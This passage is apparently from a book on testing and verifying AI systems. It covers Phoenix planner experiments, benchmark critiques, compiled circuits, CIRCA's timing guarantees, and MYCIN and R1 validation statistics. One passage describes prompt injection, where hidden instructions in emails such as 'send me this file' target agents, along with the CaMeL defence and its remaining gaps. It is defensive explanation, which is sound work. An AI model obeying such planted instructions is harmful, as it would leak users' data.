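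Even with all these records, the planner was hard to predict. Cohen, Lesser and Hart reported in *Intelligent, Real-time Problem Solving* that it could control one fire within hours but fail to control another in much the same conditions. They therefore thought that claiming the planner "worked" would tell people little.

Some of their expectations were wrong. They had assumed that reflexes and planning needed separate processors because reflexes work much faster. A simple mathematical model of two tasks interrupting each other, supported by simulations, showed that the difference in speed did not justify separate processors. They made sense only if the more urgent task would otherwise take up too much of a shared processor.

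On another occasion, a model predicted that solving problems in a certain order would be most efficient, but performance was very poor in one of four experimental conditions. The group traced the failure to an assumption about the agents' design that Phoenix did not satisfy. A biologist would have to correct the model, but Cohen argued that the group should change Phoenix instead, because a corrected model would only have described a bad design precisely.

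### Wind that seemed not to matter

In one experiment, the group varied how fast the fireboss could reason while the fire burned, with winds of 3, 6 or 9 kilometres per hour. The group recorded which plan the fireboss tried first, how many plans it tried, how busy it was, how much fireline the bulldozers cut, and how long the fires took to contain.

The results seemed to show that wind speed had no effect on this last figure, even though strong winds spread forest fires. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study* lists some of the data. Twelve runs at the lowest wind speed took between 10 and 140 hours, averaging 61. Nine runs at 6 kilometres per hour averaged 59 hours.

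Part of the explanation is that the list includes only fires contained within 150 hours. Fires that the wind kept burning longer had no containment time to record, so the windier runs left in the data were those that had gone unusually well. A fair comparison would also have to include the proportion of fires that the agents failed to contain.

The group used a statistical technique called path analysis to look for further explanations. The researcher draws arrows from possible causes to effects, and the analysis estimates the strength of each arrow. A strength of 0.5 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the effect. The estimates for wind were:

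| Arrow | Strength |
|---|---|
| From wind speed to the amount of fireline | 0.363 |
| From the amount of fireline to containment time | 0.892 |
| From wind speed directly to containment time | −0.377 |

Stronger wind made the bulldozers cut more fireline, which took longer. This indirect effect is 0.363 × 0.892 = 0.324. Adding wind's direct effect of −0.377 gives a total of −0.053. Someone who looked only at the total would have missed two sizeable effects that nearly cancelled out.

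The direct effect is still strange, because taken literally it means that agents who cut the same amount of fireline finish sooner in a stronger wind. The missing fires may explain this too, since the slowest runs in strong winds were the most likely to reach the time limit. Path analysis cannot settle the question because the researcher chooses the causal arrows. A better test would be to let every fire burn until the agents contained it or the whole forest had burned.

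### Repairs that caused later failures

Plans in Phoenix often failed because the wind changed or a bulldozer fell behind, and the planner then tried to repair them. The average time this takes depends on the order in which the planner tries its repair methods. Suppose a quick repair takes 10 minutes and works half the time, while a thorough one takes 60 minutes and works 90% of the time. Trying the quick one first takes 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes on average, compared with 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 61 minutes for the reverse order.

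In *Failure Recovery*, Howe and Cohen (1991) built a model of the cost of recovery and tested its assumptions in Phoenix. One experiment measured how recovery normally went, and another compared two strategies for choosing a repair. They then redesigned the set of repairs to lower the cost predicted by the model, and compared the new set with the old one.

A model like this can miss an important drawback of a repair that solves the immediate problem but causes another failure later. For example, a planner might save time by sending a bulldozer along a shorter route, but the bulldozer could then run out of fuel because the new route has no fuel truck. Howe and Cohen (1996), in *Detecting and Explaining Dependencies in Execution Traces*, looked for such effects by searching records of Phoenix runs for cases where a particular failure followed a particular repair unusually often.

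Suppose the records contain 960 repairs, and the experimenter wants to know whether repair A leads to failure B:

| | Failure B came next | Another failure came next |
|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 50 | 30 |
| Any other repair | 240 | 640 |

Failure B followed repair A 63% of the time and other repairs only 27% of the time. To judge whether this could be chance, the experimenter calculates the number expected in each cell if the type of repair made no difference. For repair A and failure B, this is about 24, compared with the observed 50. The G-test combines the four cells:

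G = 2 × the sum of [observed × ln(observed / expected)]

Here G is about 39. If the repair made no difference, G would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many observations in the same proportions, G would be 3.9. *Dependency Detection* (Howe, 1996) gives an example from Phoenix in which G was 6.79, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

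The program tested every pattern in which a type of failure followed a particular type of repair, a particular type of earlier failure, or a combination of the two. With 10 types of failure and 8 types of repair, there are 80 + 100 + 800 = 980 such patterns. If none of them reflected a real connection, about 49 would still pass the 5% test by chance. The program removed patterns that duplicated one another, but this would not remove all the accidental ones.

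The statistics were therefore only a way to find possible causes of failure. Howe (1992), in *Analyzing Failure Recovery to Improve Planner Design*, traced a suspicious pattern to the parts of the plans involved, worked out how a particular repair could be causing a particular failure, and changed the planner accordingly. The change removed one source of failure and reduced the total number of failures. This is much better evidence than the original pattern because Howe intervened on the suspected cause.

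The group also studied how early a planner should give up on a failing plan. Suppose a bulldozer has 4 kilometres of fireline left to cut, and each hour it has an 80% chance of cutting 1 kilometre and otherwise makes no progress. Its chance of finishing in time is 74% with 5 hours left and 41% with 4 hours left. A planner that gives up with 5 hours left will usually abandon a plan that would have worked, but one that waits another hour has less time to try something else.

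In *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*, Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992) found in experiments that warning limits set by hand worked well. They also used a model of the plan's progress to derive a method for setting the limits automatically.

### Findings about one version of one program

Howe's experiments also gave evidence that such findings can be narrow. *Applications and Extensions of Dependency Detection* (Howe, 1996) describes how the group recorded the significant patterns in one version of Phoenix, changed how it chose repairs, and recorded the patterns again. They later added two new types of repair and recorded the patterns a third time. To their surprise, the three sets had little in common. The first and third versions, which differed most, shared the fewest patterns.

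Howe saw a possible use for this, since the overlap might measure how similar two planners or environments were. But it also means that a fairly small change to a planner may make a list of its weaknesses out of date. This would be a serious problem for a system like XCON, half of whose rules changed every year.

In other sciences, the strongest results are those that hold in different laboratories. Cohen therefore thought it missed the point of replication for all AI researchers to use the same simulated world, as some hoped they would to make results comparable. Researchers needed to know which results should carry over to other systems, and a model can help with this. The formula for repairing schedules, for example, should apply to any problem that fits its assumptions, whatever program uses the heuristic.

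Statistical models can also predict well without explaining much. According to *What Makes Planners Predictable?* (2008), models fitted to planners' results on a large set of standard problems predicted whether a planner would succeed with 91% to 99% accuracy. Some needed results from only a tenth of the problems. The typical error in predicting running time ranged from 3 to 496 seconds.

This is strong evidence that planners are not simply unpredictable, but a high accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. If a planner solves only 5% of the problems, always predicting failure will be right 95% of the time. And if a model shows that a planner usually fails on problems with many objects, we still don't know which part of the planner to change, or whether the pattern will hold after the change. The researchers analysed their fitted models to find out why they worked, and reported that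 more information about the problems generally improved accuracy.

### Why benchmarks were not enough

In 1990, Cohen and Howe sent a short paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Enough*, to a NASA workshop on benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing agents. They accepted that benchmarks were a small improvement because they at least standardised what researchers demonstrated. But they worried that builders would aim for a high score and treat any other interesting behaviour as a bug to remove. In an experiment, researchers need to measure both how well a system performs and the factors they think are responsible.

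Even the score may not measure what a designer wants. In the 1990 survey, Cohen mentions Eskey and Zweben, who found a correlation of only 0.26 between the usual measure of how much learning speeds up a program and a measure closer to their goals.

Cohen (1995), in *The Purposes of Experiments*, imagines a researcher who compares two popular learning algorithms to find out which is faster but cannot say how anyone would use the answer. He contrasts this with a study that compares identical twins raised together with those raised apart, to find out which effects come from genes and which from upbringing. Cohen thought experiments without a question like this rarely interested anyone except the people who ran them.

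*AI Agents That Matter* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, describes a modern version of this problem. Several teams had built elaborate agents that used language models to write short programs. The agents criticised their own answers, debugged their code or searched through many alternatives, and the teams attributed the agents' high scores to these features. Kapoor and colleagues compared the agents with much simpler methods. One asked the same model again, up to five times, if its code failed the example tests supplied with the problem. Another did the same but gradually made the model's answers more random.

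The best elaborate agents were not significantly more accurate than the second simple method, and one of them cost more than 50 times as much to run. The benchmark scores were real, but the builders had not tested whether the elaborate features produced them. This comparison is the substitution experiment that Cohen and Howe recommended in 1988, with a plain loop replacing the complex component.

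Elaborate agents may still be worthwhile despite this result. The problems were short and came with tests, which makes trying again unusually effective. An agent that has to plan a long project cannot always tell that its first attempt has failed. Researchers also have to repeat the control for each kind of task, since Kim and colleagues found that the same kind of agent team could help on one task and do harm on another.

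## Building systems whose behaviour follows from their design

Checkers, proofs and experiments are all applied to a system that is already designed. Some researchers thought this was too late and wanted to restrict the design from the start, so that builders could predict how the system would behave.

Rushby had some sympathy with this view. He thought that rule-checking tools treated the symptoms of unreliable rule bases rather than the causes. He compared rules to assembly language, the low-level code in which programmers once wrote a computer's instructions one by one. Conventional programmers had since moved to languages closer to their own thinking, and Rushby suggested that AI programmers might do the same by writing explicit models of their subject.

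### Generating rules from a model

In *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, Pearce (1988) tried this on a satellite's electrical supply. He started with a qualitative model, which describes a device in terms such as "low" and "normal" instead of exact numbers. A program simulated the failure of each component and recorded the symptoms. A learning algorithm then turned these examples into rules for inferring the cause from the symptoms.

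Suppose a much simpler satellite has a solar panel, a charger, a battery, and a radio protected by a fuse. In sunlight, the simulated failures might look like this:

| Failed component | Panel output | Battery | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | None | Draining | On |
| Charger | Normal | Draining | On |
| Fuse | Normal | Charging | Off |

A learning algorithm could produce these rules:

- If the panel has no output, then the panel has failed.
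- If the panel output is normal and the battery is draining, then the charger has failed.
- If the radio is off, then the fuse has blown.

The rules diagnose every failure in the table correctly. But the model doesn't include a broken radio, so the rules will misdiagnose one as a failed fuse. They will also miss a broken charger if the panel has failed too, because each example contained only one failure.

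Pearce's rules were likewise 100% accurate on the model they came from, so engineers mainly had to check whether the model behaved like the satellite. Rushby compared the model to source code and the rules to the machine code compiled from it. Engineers can check the model against what they know about each component, which is easier than judging the combined effect of many rules. If the satellite's design changes, they can revise the model and regenerate the rules.

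Pearce compared the generated system with an existing one that people had written by hand. Rushby reports the results:

| | Hand-written system | Generated system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by a rule-checking program | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated failures diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Relative development time | 1 | 0.5 |

This test is too small to show how much better the generated system was. The systems differed on four failures, and the generated one was right each time. If they were equally good, one or the other would be right all four times with a probability of one in eight. A system that diagnoses only 81% of failures correctly would still have about a 5% chance of getting 14 right in a row.

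The other figures also need caution. A learning algorithm that works from consistent examples is unlikely to produce contradictory rules, so the lack of warnings is unsurprising. The hand-written system came first, so some of the time saved may reflect what people had already learned about the satellite. The hand-written system may also have been an unusually poor example of its kind. Still, the generated rules worked on a separate satellite simulator, which suggests the qualitative model was reasonably accurate for those 14 failures.

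Some faults can be recognised only from how readings change over time, and the learning algorithms of the period had trouble with them. *Inducing Temporal Fault Diagnostic Rules from a Qualitative Model* describes how a newer learning program, Golem, produced rules for diagnosing such faults in a satellite's power supply. A more basic limit is that somebody has to understand the device well enough to model it. Engineers had designed the power supply, but a comparable model of infections for MYCIN would have been much harder to write.

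### Compiling knowledge into a circuit

A generated rule base still needs an inference engine, which may take an unpredictable time to reach a conclusion. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked on an approach called situated automata, in which a compiler does the logical reasoning at the design stage. The designer describes the world and what the machine should know about it, and the compiler produces a digital circuit that updates in a fixed time on every clock tick.

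In this approach, the machine can "know" something without storing it as a sentence. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* that part of a machine carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which that part has its current value. For example, if a wire is live only when a door is open, a live wire carries the information that the door is open.

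Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give the example of a circuit that keeps track of the age of someone called Fred. It stores a minimum age, along with a bit that shows whether it has any information at all. The designer supplies two facts:

- If Fred is at least a years old and at least b years old, then he is at least as old as the larger of a and b.
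- If Fred is at least 18, then he can vote.

The compiler turns the first fact into a component that keeps the larger of two numbers, and the second into one that compares the stored number with 18. The circuit might then run like this:

| Tick | New report about Fred | Stored minimum age | "Can vote" signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing known | Off |
| 2 | At least 14 | 14 | Off |
| 3 | At least 19 | 19 | On |
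| 4 | At least 16 | 19 | On |

The circuit makes the same comparisons at every tick, however long the compiler took to work out which to include. Fred may be able to vote even when the signal is off, since he could be 40 at tick 2. The circuit can safely keep an old minimum for Fred's age because he does not get younger. To track whether a door was open, it would also need a fact about how long the door would stay open.

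Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove by induction that the stored values stay true as long as the inputs and the description of the world are correct. But if this circuit receives a false report that Fred is at least 19, the signal will stay on for ever, because the circuit never replaces a number with a smaller one.

The fixed response time can also require a huge circuit. In the worst case, the number of components grows exponentially, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling admit that the guarantee is then only academic.

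Uncertain knowledge causes a different problem, because probabilities do not combine as simply as facts. If one part of a circuit carries the information that a door is open and another that a light is on, the two together carry both facts. But something that is very likely given one piece of information may be very unlikely given two, as with the burglar alarm and the earthquake. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, therefore had designers state bounds on probabilities that were meant to remain stable, and built a prototype tool that derived circuits from those bounds.

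A companion language, Gapps, compiled goals into circuits that chose actions. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot that can talk and push blocks. In order of priority, it should avoid crashing, move a block to another room, and avoid bothering people. Usually it can meet all three goals by pushing the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot cannot get behind it without touching a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot starts pushing again. The designer doesn't have to plan for this sequence.

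A correct Gapps circuit may make no progress toward its goal, because Gapps counts an action as leading to a goal if the action is consistent with reaching the goal eventually. Kaelbling and Rosenschein would have preferred a stronger definition, but found it hard to define progress in a way that applied to every subject.

Goals can still interfere with each other. If a robot needs a hammer and a saw from different rooms, the designer can't simply combine the programs for fetching each tool, because they may call for opposite movements. The designer has to add a rule, such as getting the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

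Compiling every decision in advance is impractical for tasks with very many possible situations. For these tasks, Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggested running a planner alongside the circuit. Until the planner had an answer, the circuit could keep the robot still or, if time was running out, make it do something simple, such as drive towards its destination.

### Keeping the planner away from the controls

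CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, took this division much further. In *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) point out that a planner's worst case may take thousands of times longer than its average case. CIRCA therefore never makes the machine wait for its planner in an emergency. The planner designs a small set of reactions, a scheduler arranges them in a repeating loop, and a separate subsystem runs the loop.

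Their test case was a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm has to pick up each part before the next one arrives and pushes it off the belt. If an emergency light comes on, the arm has to press a button within 30 seconds.

In one reaction, the system tests whether the arm is holding a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds, and the loop repeats the reaction at least once every 11.2 seconds. If the arm grasps a part just after a test has started, the system will not detect it until the next test, but the part will still be in the box within 11.2 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 13.9 seconds.

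The emergency is harder, because an arm that is moving a part has to halt, put the part on the table and then press the button. Suppose each of these reactions takes 1.5 seconds. With the packing reaction, one pass through the loop takes 7.2 seconds. CIRCA assumes that each step may have to wait for a full pass, so the longest possible response is

3 × (7.2 + 1.5) = 26.1 seconds

The arm meets the deadline. Suppose the designer adds a useful 2-second reaction for stacking parts of unfamiliar shapes. Each pass then takes 9.2 seconds, and the longest response rises to 32.1 seconds. The arm is no longer guaranteed to meet the deadline, even though nothing is wrong with the new reaction. CIRCA can detect this before the arm starts work. It can then search for another plan, or run less important reactions only when there is time to spare.

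To make a plan safe, the planner works out everything that could happen from the starting states, however unlikely. Wherever a delay could lead to failure, it searches for an action that is certain to happen before the failure can. In one version of the packing problem, the planner examined 330 of more than 5,100 possible states, and its finished plan kept the arm within 158 safe ones.

The plan also has to keep the arm safe indefinitely. When a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the arm puts it on the table while the planner works out how to pack it. If the table fills up, the system stops the conveyor, so the planner can take as long as it needs. CIRCA guarantees that no part falls off the belt and that the arm responds to the light in time, but not that the box gets packed.

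These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The model includes every relevant event and the shortest time in which each danger could cause a failure.
- Every test and action works, and finishes within its stated maximum time.
- No event causes a failure instantly.
- The system can stay safe while the planner works.
- What a sensor detects remains true long enough for the system to act on it.

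A gripper that sometimes drops parts violates the second assumption. The fourth is easy to satisfy for a robot that can stop, but harder for an aircraft, which can circle only until it runs out of fuel.

Musliner and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with a system that demolishes a building. Sensors on the doors may show that the building is empty, but someone could walk in between the check and the explosion. A ring of sensors further out solves this problem. If the ring is 25 metres from the doors and nobody can run faster than 12.5 metres per second, a clear reading means that nobody outside the ring can reach the doors for at least two seconds. The explosion is safe within that time, provided that nobody was already inside the ring.

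Exploring so many states made the planner slow. In a 1997 seminar paper also called *Planning and Control*, Seppo Kuikka describes a method that ignores details until the planner needs them. Early results suggested it could make the search nearly ten times smaller. But the prototype did not yet include CIRCA's model of time, so these results don't show how much the method would help with deadlines.

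### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite approach. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed one system to build a model of the world from its sensors, one to plan, and one to carry out the plan. Brooks's "subsumption architecture" instead connected sensors to actions through layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central model or planner. Higher layers could override lower ones. Builders tested and adjusted each layer on a real robot before adding the next.

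Suppose one layer makes a robot drift to the right, and another turns it left whenever it comes within 30 centimetres of an obstacle. In a corridor, the robot will follow the right-hand wall, although neither layer has a rule about walls. At an open door on the right, it may turn into the room. The builder can read both layers in a minute but may discover this behaviour only by watching the robot.

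This approach has an advantage over CIRCA's, because the robot has no model that can be wrong. If someone moves a chair, the robot avoids it in its new place. Kaelbling and Rosenschein agreed that designing a robot one behaviour at a time discouraged researchers from pursuing unnecessary generality. But they thought it tended to produce very specific behaviours instead of elements that builders could recombine for other tasks.

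Musliner and colleagues acknowledged that hand-built reactive robots had been quite successful, but they were concerned that nobody had proved such robots would react quickly enough. A robot tuned in an office where people walk around may be too slow for a warehouse with forklift trucks, and trials in the office would not reveal this.

### What a guarantee costs

Musliner and colleagues compared CIRCA's guarantees to an error-correcting code for sending data. The code corrects only known kinds of error and uses some of the network's capacity, but it is worth having if the survival of a space shuttle depends on the message. Similarly, CIRCA reserves time for the worst case. When the worst case does not occur, much of that time goes unused, although the system can fill some of it with less important reactions.

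They suggested measuring the flexibility of a guaranteed system as the fraction of possible worlds it is known to handle. This measure is useful for safety, but it doesn't count what a system does well without a guarantee. One of Brooks's robots might cope with many more rooms than anyone could list or model.

Requiring guarantees also limits which problems a system can handle. CIRCA works best where the machine can always observe its own state and act to avoid dangerous ones. MYCIN's task would not have qualified, because doctors often needed its advice before the laboratory had identified the organism. For such a task, builders may be able to guarantee only a minimum requirement, such as never recommending a drug the patient is known to be allergic to.

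*Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) advised engineers with immediate safety-critical projects to try to replace the AI with something else, even though Harper was himself developing design methods for robots based on simple behaviours. If the customer would not agree, the engineers should isolate the AI or connect it to conventional components that could block dangerous actions. If that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project.

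Developers now put similar barriers around language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases involving agents that ran code. Developers can read such rules easily, but the rules stop only the kinds of action that their writers thought to describe.

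*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a more tightly restricted design meant to protect agents that read emails and documents from strangers. These may contain hidden instructions, such as "send me this file". In CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the documents but cannot take any action. A conventional interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would break a security policy.

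A hidden instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. It may still change a value the program uses, such as an email address, so the policy has to specify who may receive which data. On a standard set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the work, so if the second model misreads an invoice, the program may still pay the wrong amount to an approved supplier.

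## What tests against human experts can show

A guarantee that a system will never do certain things is little evidence of how good its advice is. To judge the advice, builders usually gave the system a set of cases, compared its answers with those of human experts, and treated the result as a forecast of how it would do in practice. Such tests were attractive for systems that nobody could analyse on paper, but Parnas and Dijkstra had given reasons to doubt that success on a few cases was much evidence about the others.

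Many builders did not test their systems carefully enough to settle the matter. Balci and Smith (1986), in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, complained that most validation had been informal and that some was of dubious value. MYCIN and R1 both went through formal tests, with very different results.

### MYCIN against nine human prescribers

MYCIN's builders evaluated it three times. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, experts in the first two studies reviewed its advice on patients with bacterial infections of the blood and approved about 75% of it. The builders were unsure how to interpret this figure. It seemed low for an expert program, but nobody had measured how often the experts would approve of one another's advice. The experts also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human consultant.

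The third study dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten past cases of infectious meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with no more than three caused by viruses. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment from a summary of the case up to the point of treatment. The eight were five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. With the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

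Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
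|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist A | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist B | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist C | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist D | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist E | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, 65%, and no human prescriber scored above 62.5%. The 65% is a share of individual ratings, not of cases as Rushby reports. MYCIN's prescriptions had the approval of most evaluators in seven out of ten cases, as did those of the doctors who had treated the patients.

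A lead of two ratings in 80 is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The 80 ratings provide less evidence than 80 separate trials would, because they concern only ten patients. Even if the ten had been a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 35% and 93%. The prescribers as a group differed by more than chance would explain, but much of that difference came from the student's low score. The study is good evidence that MYCIN's advice on hard cases of meningitis was about as acceptable as a specialist's.

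The test result is a poor predictor of how often doctors in an ordinary hospital would have accepted the advice, because a physician had chosen difficult cases for the test. Yu and colleagues thought the evaluators would have agreed more often about routine cases. They also left open whether practising doctors would use the program and whether patients would benefit.

### Whose answer counts as right

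Drawing on work by Gaschnig and colleagues, Rushby describes two possible standards for such a test. One is the objectively correct answer, and the other is the answer experts give when they have the same information as the system. He advises builders to choose one before they start work on the system and to keep to it.

The MYCIN study used both ratings and coverage of treatable organisms as standards, and the prescribers rank differently under each. Specialist A had the best rating of any human but missed a treatable organism in one case, while Specialist E was rated 20 percentage points lower and missed none. Coverage cannot be the only standard, because a doctor can achieve it by prescribing many drugs. The doctors who treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

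For some tasks, the expert's decision affects which answer later appears correct. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the example of a bank whose expert predicts that a company will do badly. The bank withdraws its support, and the company does badly. A system that makes the same prediction will then appear to be right, even if the company would have done well with the bank's help.

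When experts are the standard, their disagreements limit the score any system can reach. In one of the meningitis cases, MYCIN and four evaluators chose penicillin alone. The other four evaluators wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's advice unacceptable, so the advice did not get majority approval. Rushby points out that if experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, it is unreasonable to expect a system to agree with one of them 90% of the time.

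Some agreement is also just luck. In an example from O'Keefe and O'Leary, a system and an expert sort 20 cases into categories A, B and C, and agree on 13 of them, or 65%. But each of them puts 65% of the cases in A, so they would often agree even if they sorted the cases at random in those proportions. The system puts 25% in B and 10% in C, and the expert 20% and 15%, so the agreement expected by chance is

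0.65 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 ≈ 0.49

A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two have filled:

kappa = (0.65 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 20 cases, even 0.32 is not significantly different from 0.

Experts make mistakes too. One of the two researchers had helped develop a system for selecting personnel, and in several test cases the system was right and the expert had missed or misread something. A test that only counted disagreements would have counted these cases against the system. In the MYCIN design, someone else judges both the human and the computer answers, which avoids this problem.

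### Fifty orders for R1

The plan for accepting R1 was to have it configure 50 orders and a panel of 12 experts examine the results. Its developers would then correct any faults, and three weeks later it would configure another 50, and so on until it was good enough. In practice, each round used only the last ten orders Digital had received. After five rounds, Digital accepted R1 for routine use.

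A year later, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and altering 40% to 50% of them.

R1's developers corrected it between rounds of testing, so at most the last ten of the 50 orders tested the version that Digital accepted. Many of the orders were also trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones on which R1 might fail. McDermott later admitted that at the end of these tests R1 "was still a very inexperienced configurer", because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

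The later figure is not a reliable measure of R1's errors either. The experts on the panel had disagreed about the right way to configure a computer, so the reviewer may have altered some configurations that other experts would have accepted. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed R1's detailed layouts. When someone eventually asked them, they explained which parts of the task mattered, but this information would have been more useful before the tests. Still, Digital's agreement with McDermott had called for at least 75% of orders to be correct, and R1 would have fallen well short of this if most of the alterations corrected real mistakes.

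Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the panel approved all ten orders in the final round, the probability of that result for a program that got 40% of such orders wrong would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 6 in 1,000. More likely, the later orders were harder or the reviewer was stricter than the panel. Testing more orders of the same easy kind would not have revealed either problem.

### What a clean test proves

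Suppose a system does answer 50 test cases correctly in a row. If it fails on a proportion p of all cases, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. With any higher failure rate, the tester would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%. Other numbers of tests give these limits:

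| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II*, point out that the usual textbook formulas assume a large set of tests, and they explore more exact methods. After ten tests without a failure, the most common formula gives an error rate of zero with no margin of error, while the exact upper limit is 26%.

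The limits in the table hold only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle in use. At the clinic where 2% of patients have an enlarged spleen, a random sample of 50 patients has a 36% chance of including nobody with the condition. If it includes nobody, the anaemia rules that always recommend iron pass every test. The conclusion that they fail less than 6% of the time is then correct for that clinic but badly wrong for the ward where half the patients have enlarged spleens.

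A random sample may also contain too few of the cases that matter most. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a system that predicts bankruptcy, which happens to roughly 2% to 5% of US firms in a year. A sample of 50 firms will usually include only one or two bankruptcies, so a system that never predicts bankruptcy can get a very high score. They therefore insist that coverage of the cases matters more than their number. But a tester who adds bankrupt firms no longer has a random sample.

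The tester can get round this by testing the two groups separately. Suppose the system is right about 98% of the surviving firms and 60% of the bankrupt ones. If 4% of firms go bankrupt, its overall accuracy is

0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 60% ≈ 96.5%

The tester can report both this figure and the 60%, though a bank would probably care more about the 60%. Digital could have tested R1 the same way, with one sample of simple orders and another of complicated ones.

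### A test that is easier to pass with fewer cases

When a system's answers are numbers, a tester can measure how far they are from an expert's. Robert O'Keefe and colleagues proposed taking the difference between the two answers in each of n cases and calculating the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation of the differences, s. A confidence interval for the true average difference is then

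d ± t × s/√n

where t comes from a standard table and is about 2.26 for ten cases at 95% confidence. If the interval includes zero, the test has found no significant difference between the system and the expert, and the system passes.

Suppose a system and an expert each score the financial health of ten companies from 0 to 100. The system's scores are on average 4 points higher, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The interval is

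4 ± 2.26 × 10/√10 = 4 ± 7.2

or from −3.2 to 11.2. This includes zero, so the system passes. Now suppose the tester uses 40 companies and finds the same mean and standard deviation. The value of t is about 2.02, the interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 7.2, and the system fails. A builder who wants the system to pass therefore has a reason to test it on as few cases as possible.

O'Keefe and O'Leary acknowledge that small samples produce wide intervals and need careful interpretation. They also report an objection by Hilden and Habbema, who thought developers should have to prove a system good, instead of assuming it is good until someone proves it bad. A tester can require such proof by deciding beforehand how large a difference is tolerable and checking that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 8 points in either direction, the results for 40 companies pass and those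 for ten do not, because with ten companies the true difference might be as large as 11 points.

Even this version measures only the average difference. If a system scores half the companies 30 points too high and the other half 30 points too low, the mean difference is zero, although every answer is badly wrong. The tester also has to check the size of individual errors.

The right amount of caution depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish the builder's risk of having a good system rejected from the user's risk of accepting a bad one. They thought a high user's risk was tolerable for R1, because the people who did the job before it had not done it very well. For a medical system, the user's risk would have to be close to zero, which requires testing far more than ten cases.

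### Getting more out of a few cases

Experts' time was the main obstacle to larger tests. In the second MYCIN study, some evaluators took more than a year to return their booklets, even though they were paid a small fee. Rushby therefore looked for ways to learn more from each case an expert had already judged.

His main proposal was to make small changes to the inputs. If ten cases contain 20 facts each, changing one fact at a time gives 200 further runs. If the system's advice changes in 12 of these, the expert has only those new results to examine. The tester can also vary the certainty that a user attaches to each fact. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest a related check in which the tester takes a figure that should not affect the advice, sets it to its highest and lowest possible values, and confirms that the advice stays the same.

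This approach favours systems that respond smoothly, as Rushby recognised, but a small change in the symptoms should sometimes lead to a different diagnosis. If the system still recommends iron after the tester adds an enlarged spleen, an expert who looks only at changes in the advice will miss the mistake. The 200 runs also cannot count as 200 independent tests in the table above, because they all lie close to the original ten cases and may leave most possible inputs untested.

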